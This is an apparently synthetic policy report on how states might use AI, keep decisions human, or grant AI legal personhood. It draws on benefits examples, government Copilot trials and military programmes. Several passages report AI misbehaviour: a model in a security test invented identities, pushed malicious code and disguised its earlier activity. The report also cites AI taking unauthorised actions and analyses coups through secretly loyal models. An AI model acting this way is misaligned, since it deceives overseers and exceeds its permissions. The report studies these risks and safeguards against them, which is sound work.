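# AI and state power: using AI to the full, keeping decisions out of its hands, or making it a legal person

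## What are the three options, and why compare an AI with a state?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that do things that would require intelligence if a human did them. Governments already use them for more than routine paperwork. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that legislators in Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI in 2023, and that within a year the French government had produced a model to help Parliament consider amendments. Newer systems can also carry out long tasks with little supervision, including work that civil servants now do. Governments therefore have to decide what role AI should have in the state, the organisation that taxes people, pays them and can use force against them.

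States have three broad options for AI. In the capability option, the state uses AI as widely as it can, as a tool that holds no rights or duties. In the separation option, AI may inform public decisions, but people and human institutions make them and carry them out. In the personhood option, the law lets an AI system, or an entity run by an AI system, hold rights and duties in its own name. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A legal person that is not a human being, such as a company, is called a juristic person.

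A disability benefit claim from a man with a bad back shows how the three options differ. Under the capability option, a ministry would let an AI system read his medical file, compare his earnings with tax records, work out what the rules give him and send the money or the refusal, perhaps within minutes. The decision would be the ministry's, and the system would have no legal standing. Under the separation option, the system could read the same file, notice that a doctor's letter is missing and recommend an answer, but an official would decide, and ministry staff would pay him or turn him down. The personhood option concerns legal status, so the law might recognise an AI-run company that processes claims under contract, owns money and appears in court as the defendant if he sues over a wrongful refusal.

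A government can combine the three options, because each settles a different question: how much AI the state uses, who decides, and who bears rights and duties. A ministry could run AI over every claim file it holds and still leave each refusal to an official. The law could make an AI-run translation company a legal person and forbid it to decide claims. Some combinations fail, though. If using AI "as widely as it can" includes letting AI make the decisions, the capability option conflicts with the separation option, so a government that wants both has to say which decisions it will reserve for officials.

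Published proposals often draw on one option without ruling out the others. Schneier on Security proposes using AI to strengthen individual people in government instead of automating a central authority's decisions. That allows a judge to choose a model as an aid, and the worry is that one company's product will spread through a whole judiciary. Brensing (2026) treats legal personhood as a precaution, a way to define what artificial entities may do and be held responsible for, whether or not they have moral standing. Whether anyone should build highly capable AI at all is a separate question.

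### Intelligence without decisions

The difference between informing a decision and making one depends on agency, the ability to pursue a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) breaks this ability down into seven capacities. An agent represents its surroundings and the actions open to it, has goals, attaches expected values to its possible actions, selects one and starts on it, plans and monitors a sequence of steps, learns when results differ from what it expected, and does all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so Chai and Railton are willing to count a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, as a very modest agent.

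They do not count some far more impressive systems as agents in the usual sense. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and the programs that recognise thousands of kinds of object in photographs only predict and categorise. A benefits office could own such a model. It might estimate better than any official whether a claimant meets the conditions, but it would not decide the claim, because an official or another program has to turn the estimate into a payment or a refusal. If the office connected the same model directly to the payment system, the combined system would decide. The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023) gives the converse example in *The Handover* of a thermostat, which turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why.

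Today's AI agents combine the two abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts a tool, which carries out an instruction such as "send this email", with an agent, which pursues an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction" and works out the steps itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that agency shows in organised behaviour over time, which includes timing, waiting and deliberately doing nothing. In a benefits office, for example, an agent told to clear a backlog chooses which files to open first and which claimants to chase for documents, and those choices affect people before anyone makes a formal decision.

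Agents also vary in how much they can do on their own. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scale of autonomy, starting with systems that only propose an action for a person to approve. Systems further up act alone on well-defined subtasks, or hand control back when they meet something unexpected. Those at the top run continuously, subject only to a human override.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) disputes that any of this is agency. It argues that AI systems get their aims from outside and that even their randomness is a design choice. On this view they remain complex tools, and talk of AI agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them. The claim that they are tools is hard to reconcile with how recent systems behave. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts how the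 UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cyber-security test on Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic. In pursuit of its goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to talk a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. As Fourie presents the case, people set the goal, but the model chose the steps. A government deciding which AI systems to use needs a word for systems that can do this. The warning about responsibility still holds, because calling a system an agent describes how it behaves without settling who must answer for it.

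### The state as an artificial man

An artificial agent is anything people have made that can decide and act as a unit. States and companies fit this definition, and they existed before AI agents did.

The comparison is older than computers. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) with automata, "Engines that move themselves by springs and wheeles as doth a watch". He reasoned that if a heart is a spring and the joints are wheels, people can build an artificial animal, and then an artificial man. That artificial man is the state, which is bigger and stronger than the natural people who make it for their protection. The picture at the front of the book shows a giant whose body is made up of small human figures.

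Hobbes wanted a machine because he was writing amid the upheaval of the English Civil War and just after the Thirty Years War, and he thought that people tended to be stupider in groups than alone. He preferred monarchy but knew that a monarch might be a fool. As Runciman reads him, the machine was meant to work regardless of the talents of whoever was in charge.

Hobbes's state can make things happen on a scale that no individual could manage, a power Runciman calls "superagency". Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own, any more than he thinks a watch can reason. Runciman therefore finds it attractive but wrong to treat the state as an early AI, as the historian George Dyson nearly did in 1997 when he described Leviathan as a diffuse artificial organism that resembled the distributed computing then on its way. If Runciman is right, states and AI systems resemble each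 other in their power to act, but states have no special ability to think. That is a reason to examine closely any arrangement in which AI does the thinking and the state supplies the force.

### What states and companies share with AI

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers put companies in this category before Runciman did. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), he pointed out that a corporation solves problems and decides how best to reach its goals, so it fits a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. He also thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots was very small. Runciman adds the state to the comparison. In his account, modern states and companies came first, transformed human life in what he calls the First Singularity, and then had the power to build thinking machines.

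Runciman sees states as machine-like partly because they last. A state can promise a pension to a woman of twenty and pay it fifty years later, when every minister who voted for it is dead. In an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*), he links this durability to the state being impersonal, since presidents come and go while the machine carries on. He counts that as a great benefit because personal rule is inefficient and corrupt.

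He also argues that modern states and companies are replicable. Earlier forms of rule were hard to copy elsewhere, he says, whereas the modern form works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. This is probably the weakest part of his case. Oliver Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, replies that feudalism spread widely too, and that colonialism, conflict and revolution formed today's states in ways that the word "replication" hides. The comparison with AI is also loose, since nobody has ever copied a state as exactly as an engineer can copy a program.

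The most interesting reason concerns decisions that cannot be traced to any member. Runciman reminds Lewis of meetings that leave everyone in the room wondering how the result came about. His example was fresh: in November 2023 the board of the AI company OpenAI had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. To Runciman this showed that an organisation's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm in the machine or the brains of the people. (Altman was back within days, so the formal structure was evidently not the whole story either.)

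For example, suppose three officials judge a claim for a benefit that is due only if the claimant is both ill enough and poor enough.

| | Ill enough? | Poor enough? | Is the benefit due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the office votes on each condition and then applies the rule, it grants the benefit, even though two of its three members think the claim should fail. If it votes on the outcome, it refuses. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The decision depends partly on the procedure, so anyone who wants to predict the office's behaviour has to study the office as well as the officials. The philosopher Christian List, whose work Fourie summarises, concludes more generally that firms, courts and states really are agents, because we can't make sense of their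 behaviour without seeing them as pursuing goals.

Runciman worries that states, companies and AI systems might cooperate in ways that leave human beings out, since they may have more in common with one another than with human beings. People tend to picture a contest between humanity and AI instead, but he suggests that such cooperation may already be happening. Some testimony is consistent with this. For a report on British government, New Statesman (2026) drew on dozens of interviews with current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, and described a quiet handover of control in the advice and intelligence behind government decisions. Although most interviewees were anonymous and interviews cannot measure how far the change has gone, the interviewees were in a position to notice it.

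In *Cyborgs Old & New*, Blake Smith reads Runciman's book as arguing that states and companies are both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it, provided that people first repair their relationship with these institutions. The final chapters consider how states and companies can live alongside AI. By Eagleton's account, they arrive at a choice between giving AI more political power, which would bring better answers but worse accountability, and widening public participation, which would bring better accountability but worse answers. This report instead divides the options into capability, separation and personhood, which leaves open a possibility that Runciman's choice seems to rule out, that a state might use AI's better answers and keep the decisions in human hands.

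### The people inside the machine

Steve Donoghue points out an obvious weakness in the comparison in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*. States and companies consist of human beings and cannot exist apart from them, while AI increasingly runs without the people who made it. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, makes a similar point about companies: one can ultimately trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. Manuel Velasquez, as Fourie reports, makes a philosophical version of the argument. He holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind.

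The officials' vote partly answers Velasquez because, although every act in that office is some person's act, the outcome depends on a procedure that none of the three controls. The vote does not answer Donoghue. The man with the bad back can explain himself to a caseworker, who may see that the form has missed something, and he can go to a judge. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, leak it or resign, and they have careers and reputations to lose. A state made of people gives citizens many such protections. Replacing those people with software removes the protections unless the state deliberately puts something in their place.

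Runciman partly concedes this, writing that states and companies have so far never entirely escaped their human make-up and that thinking machines may change that. So the objection weakens his analogy more than his worry. States and AI systems can do similar things, but states are made of people, which has done much to keep their power tolerable, and AI systems are not.

### Three tests

Each option, alone or in combination, faces the same three tests. The first is human control, the ability of identifiable people to direct, correct and stop a system. For the benefit claim, this means that a particular person can change the instructions, reverse a wrong refusal and switch the system off. Those people must be identifiable because, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns, AI agents can split, swarm and transact faster than anyone can follow, so a state may not even know which agent acted or whose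 it was. A nominal supervisor is not enough. Near the top of the scale in *The Law of Stop*, the human is at most an occasional overseer, who may learn of a mistake only after it has affected thousands of claimants.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. A parliament can vote for a generous benefit when the government lacks the staff to pay it on time, leaving claimants without money they are entitled to. High capacity doesn't make a policy good, since an office that can pay everyone quickly can also cut everyone off quickly.

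Accountability requires someone to explain a decision, be open to sanctions for it and repair the harm. An apology without compensation falls short, as does compensation from a body that won't give its reasons. AI has already made these requirements harder to meet outside government. Fourie notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions, and that nobody had attributed those actions to a particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. Making AI a legal person might close such a gap or widen it. Chesterman fears it would widen it, because people could hide behind an artificial defendant that owns nothing.

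An arrangement can do well on one test and badly on another. An automated benefits office that pays most claims within the hour, and that a minister can shut down with one instruction, does well on capacity and control. It still fails on accountability if it turns away the man with the bad back and nobody in the office can tell him why.

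## What could a state gain by using as much AI as it can?

The capability option is attractive because a benefits office that pays most claims within the hour would be a great improvement on one that takes months, even if it had other faults. How much a state gains depends on what causes the delays. Suppose the man with the bad back waits 100 days for a decision. Officials work on his file for two of those days, and the rest of the delay comes from queues and a missing doctor's letter. A system that reads the file instantly would save him two days, while one that notices the missing letter on the first day instead of the sixtieth might save him two months.

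### Where the extra capacity would come from

The most obvious use is reading and sorting cases. An AI system extracts the facts from a file, checks them against the rules and separates simple claims from incomplete or doubtful ones, so officials can concentrate on claims that need judgement. American agencies already do some of this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 17 AI uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits processing, about half of the uses the agency reported. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to identify possible nodules in lung scans to help clinicians make diagnoses, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

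A fraud detection system scores each claim by how far it departs from similar claims or from other records, and investigators look at the claims with the highest scores. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) cite its existing use on claims to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and expect similar gains in tax enforcement. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. Investigators now have 5,850 claims to search instead of 100,000, and fraud is about fifteen times as common among them. But about 85% of the flagged claims are honest, so an office that stopped payments because of a flag alone would mostly penalise honest claimants.

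AI can also help draft rules. A model can search existing law for provisions that a new rule would contradict, write a first draft of the rule, and test it on thousands of past cases to show who would gain or lose. It does not shorten the consultation or the vote, which may take most of the time.

A state could use AI to offer services at any hour. The British government has piloted GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about its services. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* describes a manual review of more than 1,000 questions and answers, and gives an average reply time of 10.7 seconds. The developers plan a wider release and are exploring agents that could complete a transaction for the user. Someone on night shifts could then renew a licence at three in the morning. But a fault in such a service would affect everyone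 who asked the same question, at any hour.

In intelligence and defence, much of the work is again sorting. The Pentagon has started a pilot that uses AI to manage how it classifies sensitive information, because it regards its old procedures as a danger to its mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The US military also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Brookings. Srivastava and Bullock argue that autonomous weapons can strike more precisely, on a larger scale and from further away, with less danger to soldiers on the side using them.

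### What governments have promised

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in some form. These governments have promised much more than they have done so far.

The United States issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on using AI in federal agencies (M-25-21) and one on buying it (M-25-22). The White House promised to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and recast each agency's chief AI officer as an advocate for the technology. It kept extra checks for "high-impact" uses, those that could affect people's rights or safety. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said in a White House statement (2025) that agencies had fallen behind largely because of bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Brookings found that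 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number in 2023. The number of projects is a poor measure of capacity, because nearly 60% of those whose stage agencies reported were still pilots or had not yet been deployed.

The UK government presents AI as part of a plan to modernise the state, and attaches a figure of £45 billion to that plan. It cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, that AI could support up to 41% of public sector tasks. However, a task that AI supports may still take a person nearly as long as before.

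In August 2025, China's State Council issued "AI Plus" guidelines that list governance among six priority fields and set a goal of more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi committed 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 that is meant to automate all its government processes.

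Japan is running one of the larger trials. AiSeek's *Government AI ‘Gennai’ launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026) reports that the Digital Agency is testing Gennai, its AI system for officials, from May 2026 to March 2027. In November the agency held a workshop where 34 officials from 27 organisations built prototype agents for problems in their own work, with help from about 20 advisers from AI companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026).

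The American military has the most detailed timetable. On 30 September 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. The team is to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, put forward a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The proposed budget includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and another $20.6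 billion for defence against drones (MeriTalk, *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command*).

Much of this concerns buying and organising. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and keep adapting them. A drone with a human pilot on the ground counts as unmanned, so the size of the programme does not show how many decisions the Pentagon will leave to machines. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons deal with that question.

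### What officials gained in trials

The best-known measurement comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The service runs digital projects across the British government. From October to December 2024, it gave 20,000 officials in a dozen organisations access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey, each picking a band for the time saved per day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

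The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial and also ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which was much less positive. Evaluators asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did. For each task, the diarists recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators then adjusted the savings, counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the official had thrown the output away or had done the task only because Copilot was there.

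| Task | Average hours saved, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department found no robust evidence that the remaining savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no difference.

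The two studies cover the same software in the same months, and their findings are compatible. The Government Digital Service asked people how much time they saved. The department subtracted the time that Copilot wasted, then asked whether the remaining time had led to more or better work. An official who saves 26 minutes can spend them on a harder case or on a lunchtime walk, which some of the department's interviewees mentioned. The department's negative finding is weak, because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it. Subtracting all the extra time Copilot took may also be too harsh, because an official who uses it to summarise a report she would otherwise never have read may have spent that time well.

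The department also observed six people working with Copilot and five without it. The Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against more than 41 for the others, and their summaries were better. They made slides in about 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. With so few people, these results are little more than anecdotes, but they suggest that measuring only the time saved can miss a loss in quality.

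A later study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), has a better design. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, and adjusted for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. There were no measurements from before the trial, and licences went to staff who volunteered or were nominated, so part of the estimated saving may be due to keener or abler staff. The department pays disability benefits, but the trial covered only its central offices. Jobcentre staff had no access to Copilot, so the result is not direct evidence about claims work.

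Japan's figure is close to the British ones. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026) reports a survey of 6,439 officials that estimated a saving of 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes a day, although 31.2% of respondents rarely or never used the system. The three figures of 19, 22 and 26 minutes all rest on users' own estimates, so a shared habit of overestimating could also explain their agreement.

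Programmers report saving more time. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) offered 2,500 licences between November 2024 and February 2025, and participants reported saving 56 minutes a day each (Markson, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, 2025). Code is probably a favourable case, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. By contrast, a caseworker who uses AI to draft a refusal may not learn that it was wrong until the appeal.

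The British figures all come from tools of 2024 and early 2025, most of which acted only when a person asked. Agents can now do far more on their own, so the old figures probably understate what the technology could save. They may still be a fair guide to what offices do with the time saved. Evidence on agents in government is thinner and mostly concerns whether they suit a task. dxw, a contractor to the UK's Department for Education, concluded in *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) that agents save no time on simple queries that staff can answer from memory, and that users must be able to recognise a wrong answer. A convincing trial would assign agents to some benefits offices at random, then compare offices with and without them on claims closed, cost per claim and decisions overturned on appeal.

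Minutes saved per official may also be the wrong measure of what a state could gain. Weiss and Lindop (2025), in *Leviathan meets the singularity*, argue that making today's services more efficient could distract governments from much larger gains from redesigning services across departments. For example, a state that already holds a man's medical and earnings records might work out what it owes him without waiting for a claim. They offer no trial to support their argument, but it fits the example of the missing letter, where the big saving came from changing the process.

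### Must the state keep up with the companies it regulates?

Supporters of the capability option also argue that regulators need AI to oversee companies that use it. Companies use AI to set prices, screen job applicants, trade and write their reports to regulators. A regulator with much less AI than they have cannot tell what they are doing, so its legal powers are of little use. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to judge whether a system is transparent. They think the problem is worst in poorer countries, where regulators face companies with far greater technical and legal resources and often depend on infrastructure they do not control.

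The premise is sound, but the conclusion needs trimming. A food inspector does not need to own a bakery. Suppose a company would gain *G* by breaking a rule. The regulator examines the relevant conduct with probability *p*, recognises a breach with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*. A company that cares only about money has reason to obey if

*p* × *q* × *F* > *G*.

If a breach is worth £1 million to a company, and the regulator looks at one case in ten and recognises half the breaches it looks at (*q* = 0.5), the fine has to exceed £20 million to deter it. If AI lets the regulator look at every case, a fine of just over £2 million is enough. A legislature could get the same deterrence without AI by setting the larger fine. But when companies use AI to make breaches harder to recognise, *q* falls towards zero and no realistic fine will deter them.

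So the regulator needs enough AI and access to recognise a breach, which can be far less AI than the companies have. Access often matters more than computing power, and governments can get access by law or as customers. An American procurement memorandum requires AI suppliers to hand over documents on how they trained their models and how the models scored in tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

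A government can see AI models before release without having the authority to block them, as an executive order of June 2026 shows. Defense One (2026) reports that the order encourages companies to let the federal government see their most advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline. It also forbids agencies to require a licence or clearance for AI products. Officials may therefore learn that a model is dangerous but be unable to stop its release by refusing a licence, however much AI their agencies use.

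### Must the state keep up with its rivals?

The other main argument is that if a rival's forces use AI to find targets, steer swarms of drones and break into networks, a state without comparable means may be unable to defend itself. It may have to give in to threats before any fighting starts. In Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*, Hegseth argues that the Pentagon's culture of avoiding risk has slowed innovation and kept the best equipment from the troops.

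By itself, this shows only that a state needs an adequate defence. A state that can stop its rival's drones does not have to own as many, which is one reason to spend money on defences against them. The case for maximum speed also depends on the leader gaining an advantage that the other side cannot later undo. That might be true of some uses of AI, but it needs its own argument. The battle that gave Project Agincourt its name offers little support for it. Hegseth chose the name because English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

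Still, a state that seeks only parity has to move quickly, because its rival keeps improving. A two-year lag that would matter little in a technology that barely changes is very long in AI. A government also does not know exactly how far its rival has got, so it may want a margin. These are good reasons to keep the delay short, but they do not justify skipping tests, because a weapon that fails in battle or attacks the wrong target does not bring a state closer to parity.

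Hegseth's own lesson from Ukraine, in the speech that Vincent reported, is that no single type of drone wins wars and that what counts is "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". That supports buying, testing and correcting in short cycles, which a state can do while letting a rival go first and copying what works. This approach also suits both sides better than a contest for the lead. Two states can be equal, but if each insists on being ahead, neither has a point at which to stop. Srivastava and Bullock add that states depend on data, computing power and skilled people that cross borders, which makes it hard for any of them to treat AI as a prize that only one can hold.

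The military argument does not carry over to the rest of government, although the White House links AI in civilian agencies to America's "global dominance". A rival's use of military drones is no reason to automate disability claims faster. The case for using AI in a benefits office has to rest on what it does for claimants.

### What AI does not supply

AI cannot give a state legal authority. The Pentagon can buy drones by the thousand, but it needs Congress to authorise the Autonomous Warfare Command as a new combatant command. The project's leaders have planned for a refusal or a delay, writing in their memorandum that the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Even then, the authority would come from existing law. Engin and colleagues call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency", and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". AI can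 remedy the second by adding ability, but it cannot supply the legitimacy missing from the first.

It also needs reliable data. A system that matches the man with the bad back to someone else's tax record will refuse him immediately, and refuse him again when he reapplies. Carelessly set file permissions can cause trouble too. Copilot searches whatever its user has permission to open, and the Government Digital Service warned that this may expose files staff should never have been able to see. The American government does not have good records of its own AI. Brookings found that agencies' lists were inconsistent from year to year, and that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks.

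Finally, someone has to judge the output. Of the people who kept diaries for the Department for Business and Trade, 22% said they had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said they had not. Nobody knows how many of the 43% overlooked such errors. Legal and policy staff, whose work depends on exact wording and context, found the tool less useful than colleagues in human resources or communications did.

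Few people in government have the skills to check AI systems. Since 2016 the US government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and Brookings found that only about 1,600 of the advertisements mentioned AI. Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full use whose developers are known, which also leaves agencies dependent on their suppliers. In early 2025 the government cut its workforce, and recent recruits, including AI specialists, were among the easiest to dismiss. A ministry that pays for its AI by dismissing ordinary caseworkers also loses the people most likely to catch a wrong refusal.

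## Could a more capable state become harder for its citizens to control?

Besides catching wrong refusals, caseworkers limit what a government can do. It cannot pay benefits, collect taxes or break up a protest unless thousands of people agree to do the work, so it has to care, at least a little, about what they will put up with. If AI does the work instead, the state can do more and needs its people less. Some researchers fear that citizens would then lose their influence slowly, without anyone planning it, while others fear that a small group would use AI to seize power quickly.

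### A slow loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the state even if every AI system did what it was told. They start from the claim that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight wars. This gave citizens some leverage even over rulers they could not vote out. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and share some power.

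History supports fairly well the claim that states treat people better when they need them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, at the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions of them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote. But a state that needs people does not always treat them better, because being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what their rulers need. When labour was scarce across Europe after the Black Death, serfdom declined in England, but lords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries.

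If the claim is right, states that need their citizens less should also answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say. This evidence is weaker. Norway is a healthy democracy even though it has a lot of oil, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found the oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods than earlier studies had, and did not find that reliance on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Oil money may do more to help bad governments survive than to ruin good ones, which would be somewhat reassuring for today's democracies.

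The rest of the argument is a forecast, which requires AI to take over so much work that most tax comes from the profits of AI instead of people's wages. That was far off when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, since by their own figures labour's share of American GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. They worry about what would happen if it fell. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxing people's work, and a cruel or stupid policy destroys a fifth of that work. Revenue drops by 12%, which any finance minister will notice. If taxes on work supplied only 5% of revenue, the same policy would cost the government 1% of its revenue.

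AI would also have to replace people inside the state. Kulveit and colleagues explain that governments would want this because AI systems, provided the government can control them, do not build up their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of personal conviction. Automation therefore removes officials who would disobey on grounds of conscience as well as those who are corrupt.

Finally, governments would have to use their new freedom in ways their citizens dislike. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Better surveillance would let the state stop protests before they grew. No country has gone through this sequence, so it is untested.

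Voters might foresee this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the fear of falling behind rival states would make it hard to stop. The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, could backfire. It would protect people from poverty but make them depend on the state for their living, whereas until now the state has depended on their earnings.

The man with the bad back is a problem for this argument, because the state pays him even though he does not work, pays little tax and would make a poor soldier. Pensioners do even better in many countries, probably because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that workers won these benefits when the state needed them, and that the state still needs the work of his relatives and neighbours. The argument then depends on whether voters can still influence the state once they have nothing but their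 votes to withhold. Nobody knows, because no modern democracy has been in that position. Carvalho (2025), at the University of Oxford, describes a similar collapse, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats it as a tail risk, unlikely but terrible, whereas Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. History cannot settle the disagreement, because most of the danger lies in the later steps of the collapse and the historical evidence is about the early ones.

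### A sudden seizure of power

Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires people to plot it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group might use AI to take over a state. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many other people to cooperate. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Machines used in place of the soldiers would have held back only if someone had designed them to.

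Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until they are in use throughout the army and the ministries. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and become far better than everyone else at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

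They want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, to let auditors check models for secret loyalties, and to share their most capable systems with several parts of government so that the legislature and the courts do not fall far behind the executive. They want governments to require official AI systems to follow the law over the wishes of whoever is in charge, to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to make sure no single person directs enough of it to take over. They also advise against merging a country's AI development into one central project unless other dangers make that necessary.

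Most of these safeguards seem cheap compared with what governments already spend on AI. They have to be in place early, because a leader who already commands automated forces can ignore a new rule. Secret loyalties are probably the hardest problem to deal with, since an audit that finds none may have missed one. A model that refuses unlawful orders must judge which orders are unlawful, and in a constitutional crisis both sides will claim to be acting lawfully.

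This too is a forecast, since no one has yet staged a coup with AI, but it is based on a long record of coups that failed when soldiers would not cooperate. The safeguards would do little about gradual disempowerment, because every system in a ministry could obey the law while voters lost influence over the ministry.

### How many people does an unlawful order need?

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs *n* people, each person has an independent chance *p* of refusing it or exposing it, and a single refusal or leak is enough to stop it. The chance that the order goes through is then

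(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Let *p* be 1 in 1,000, an invented figure based on the assumption that people are very obedient. The last column of the table adds a 1 in 20 chance that the leader has filled every post with loyalists who will never refuse.

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses or exposes the order | With a 1 in 20 chance that all are loyalists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% |
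| 1,000 | 37% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

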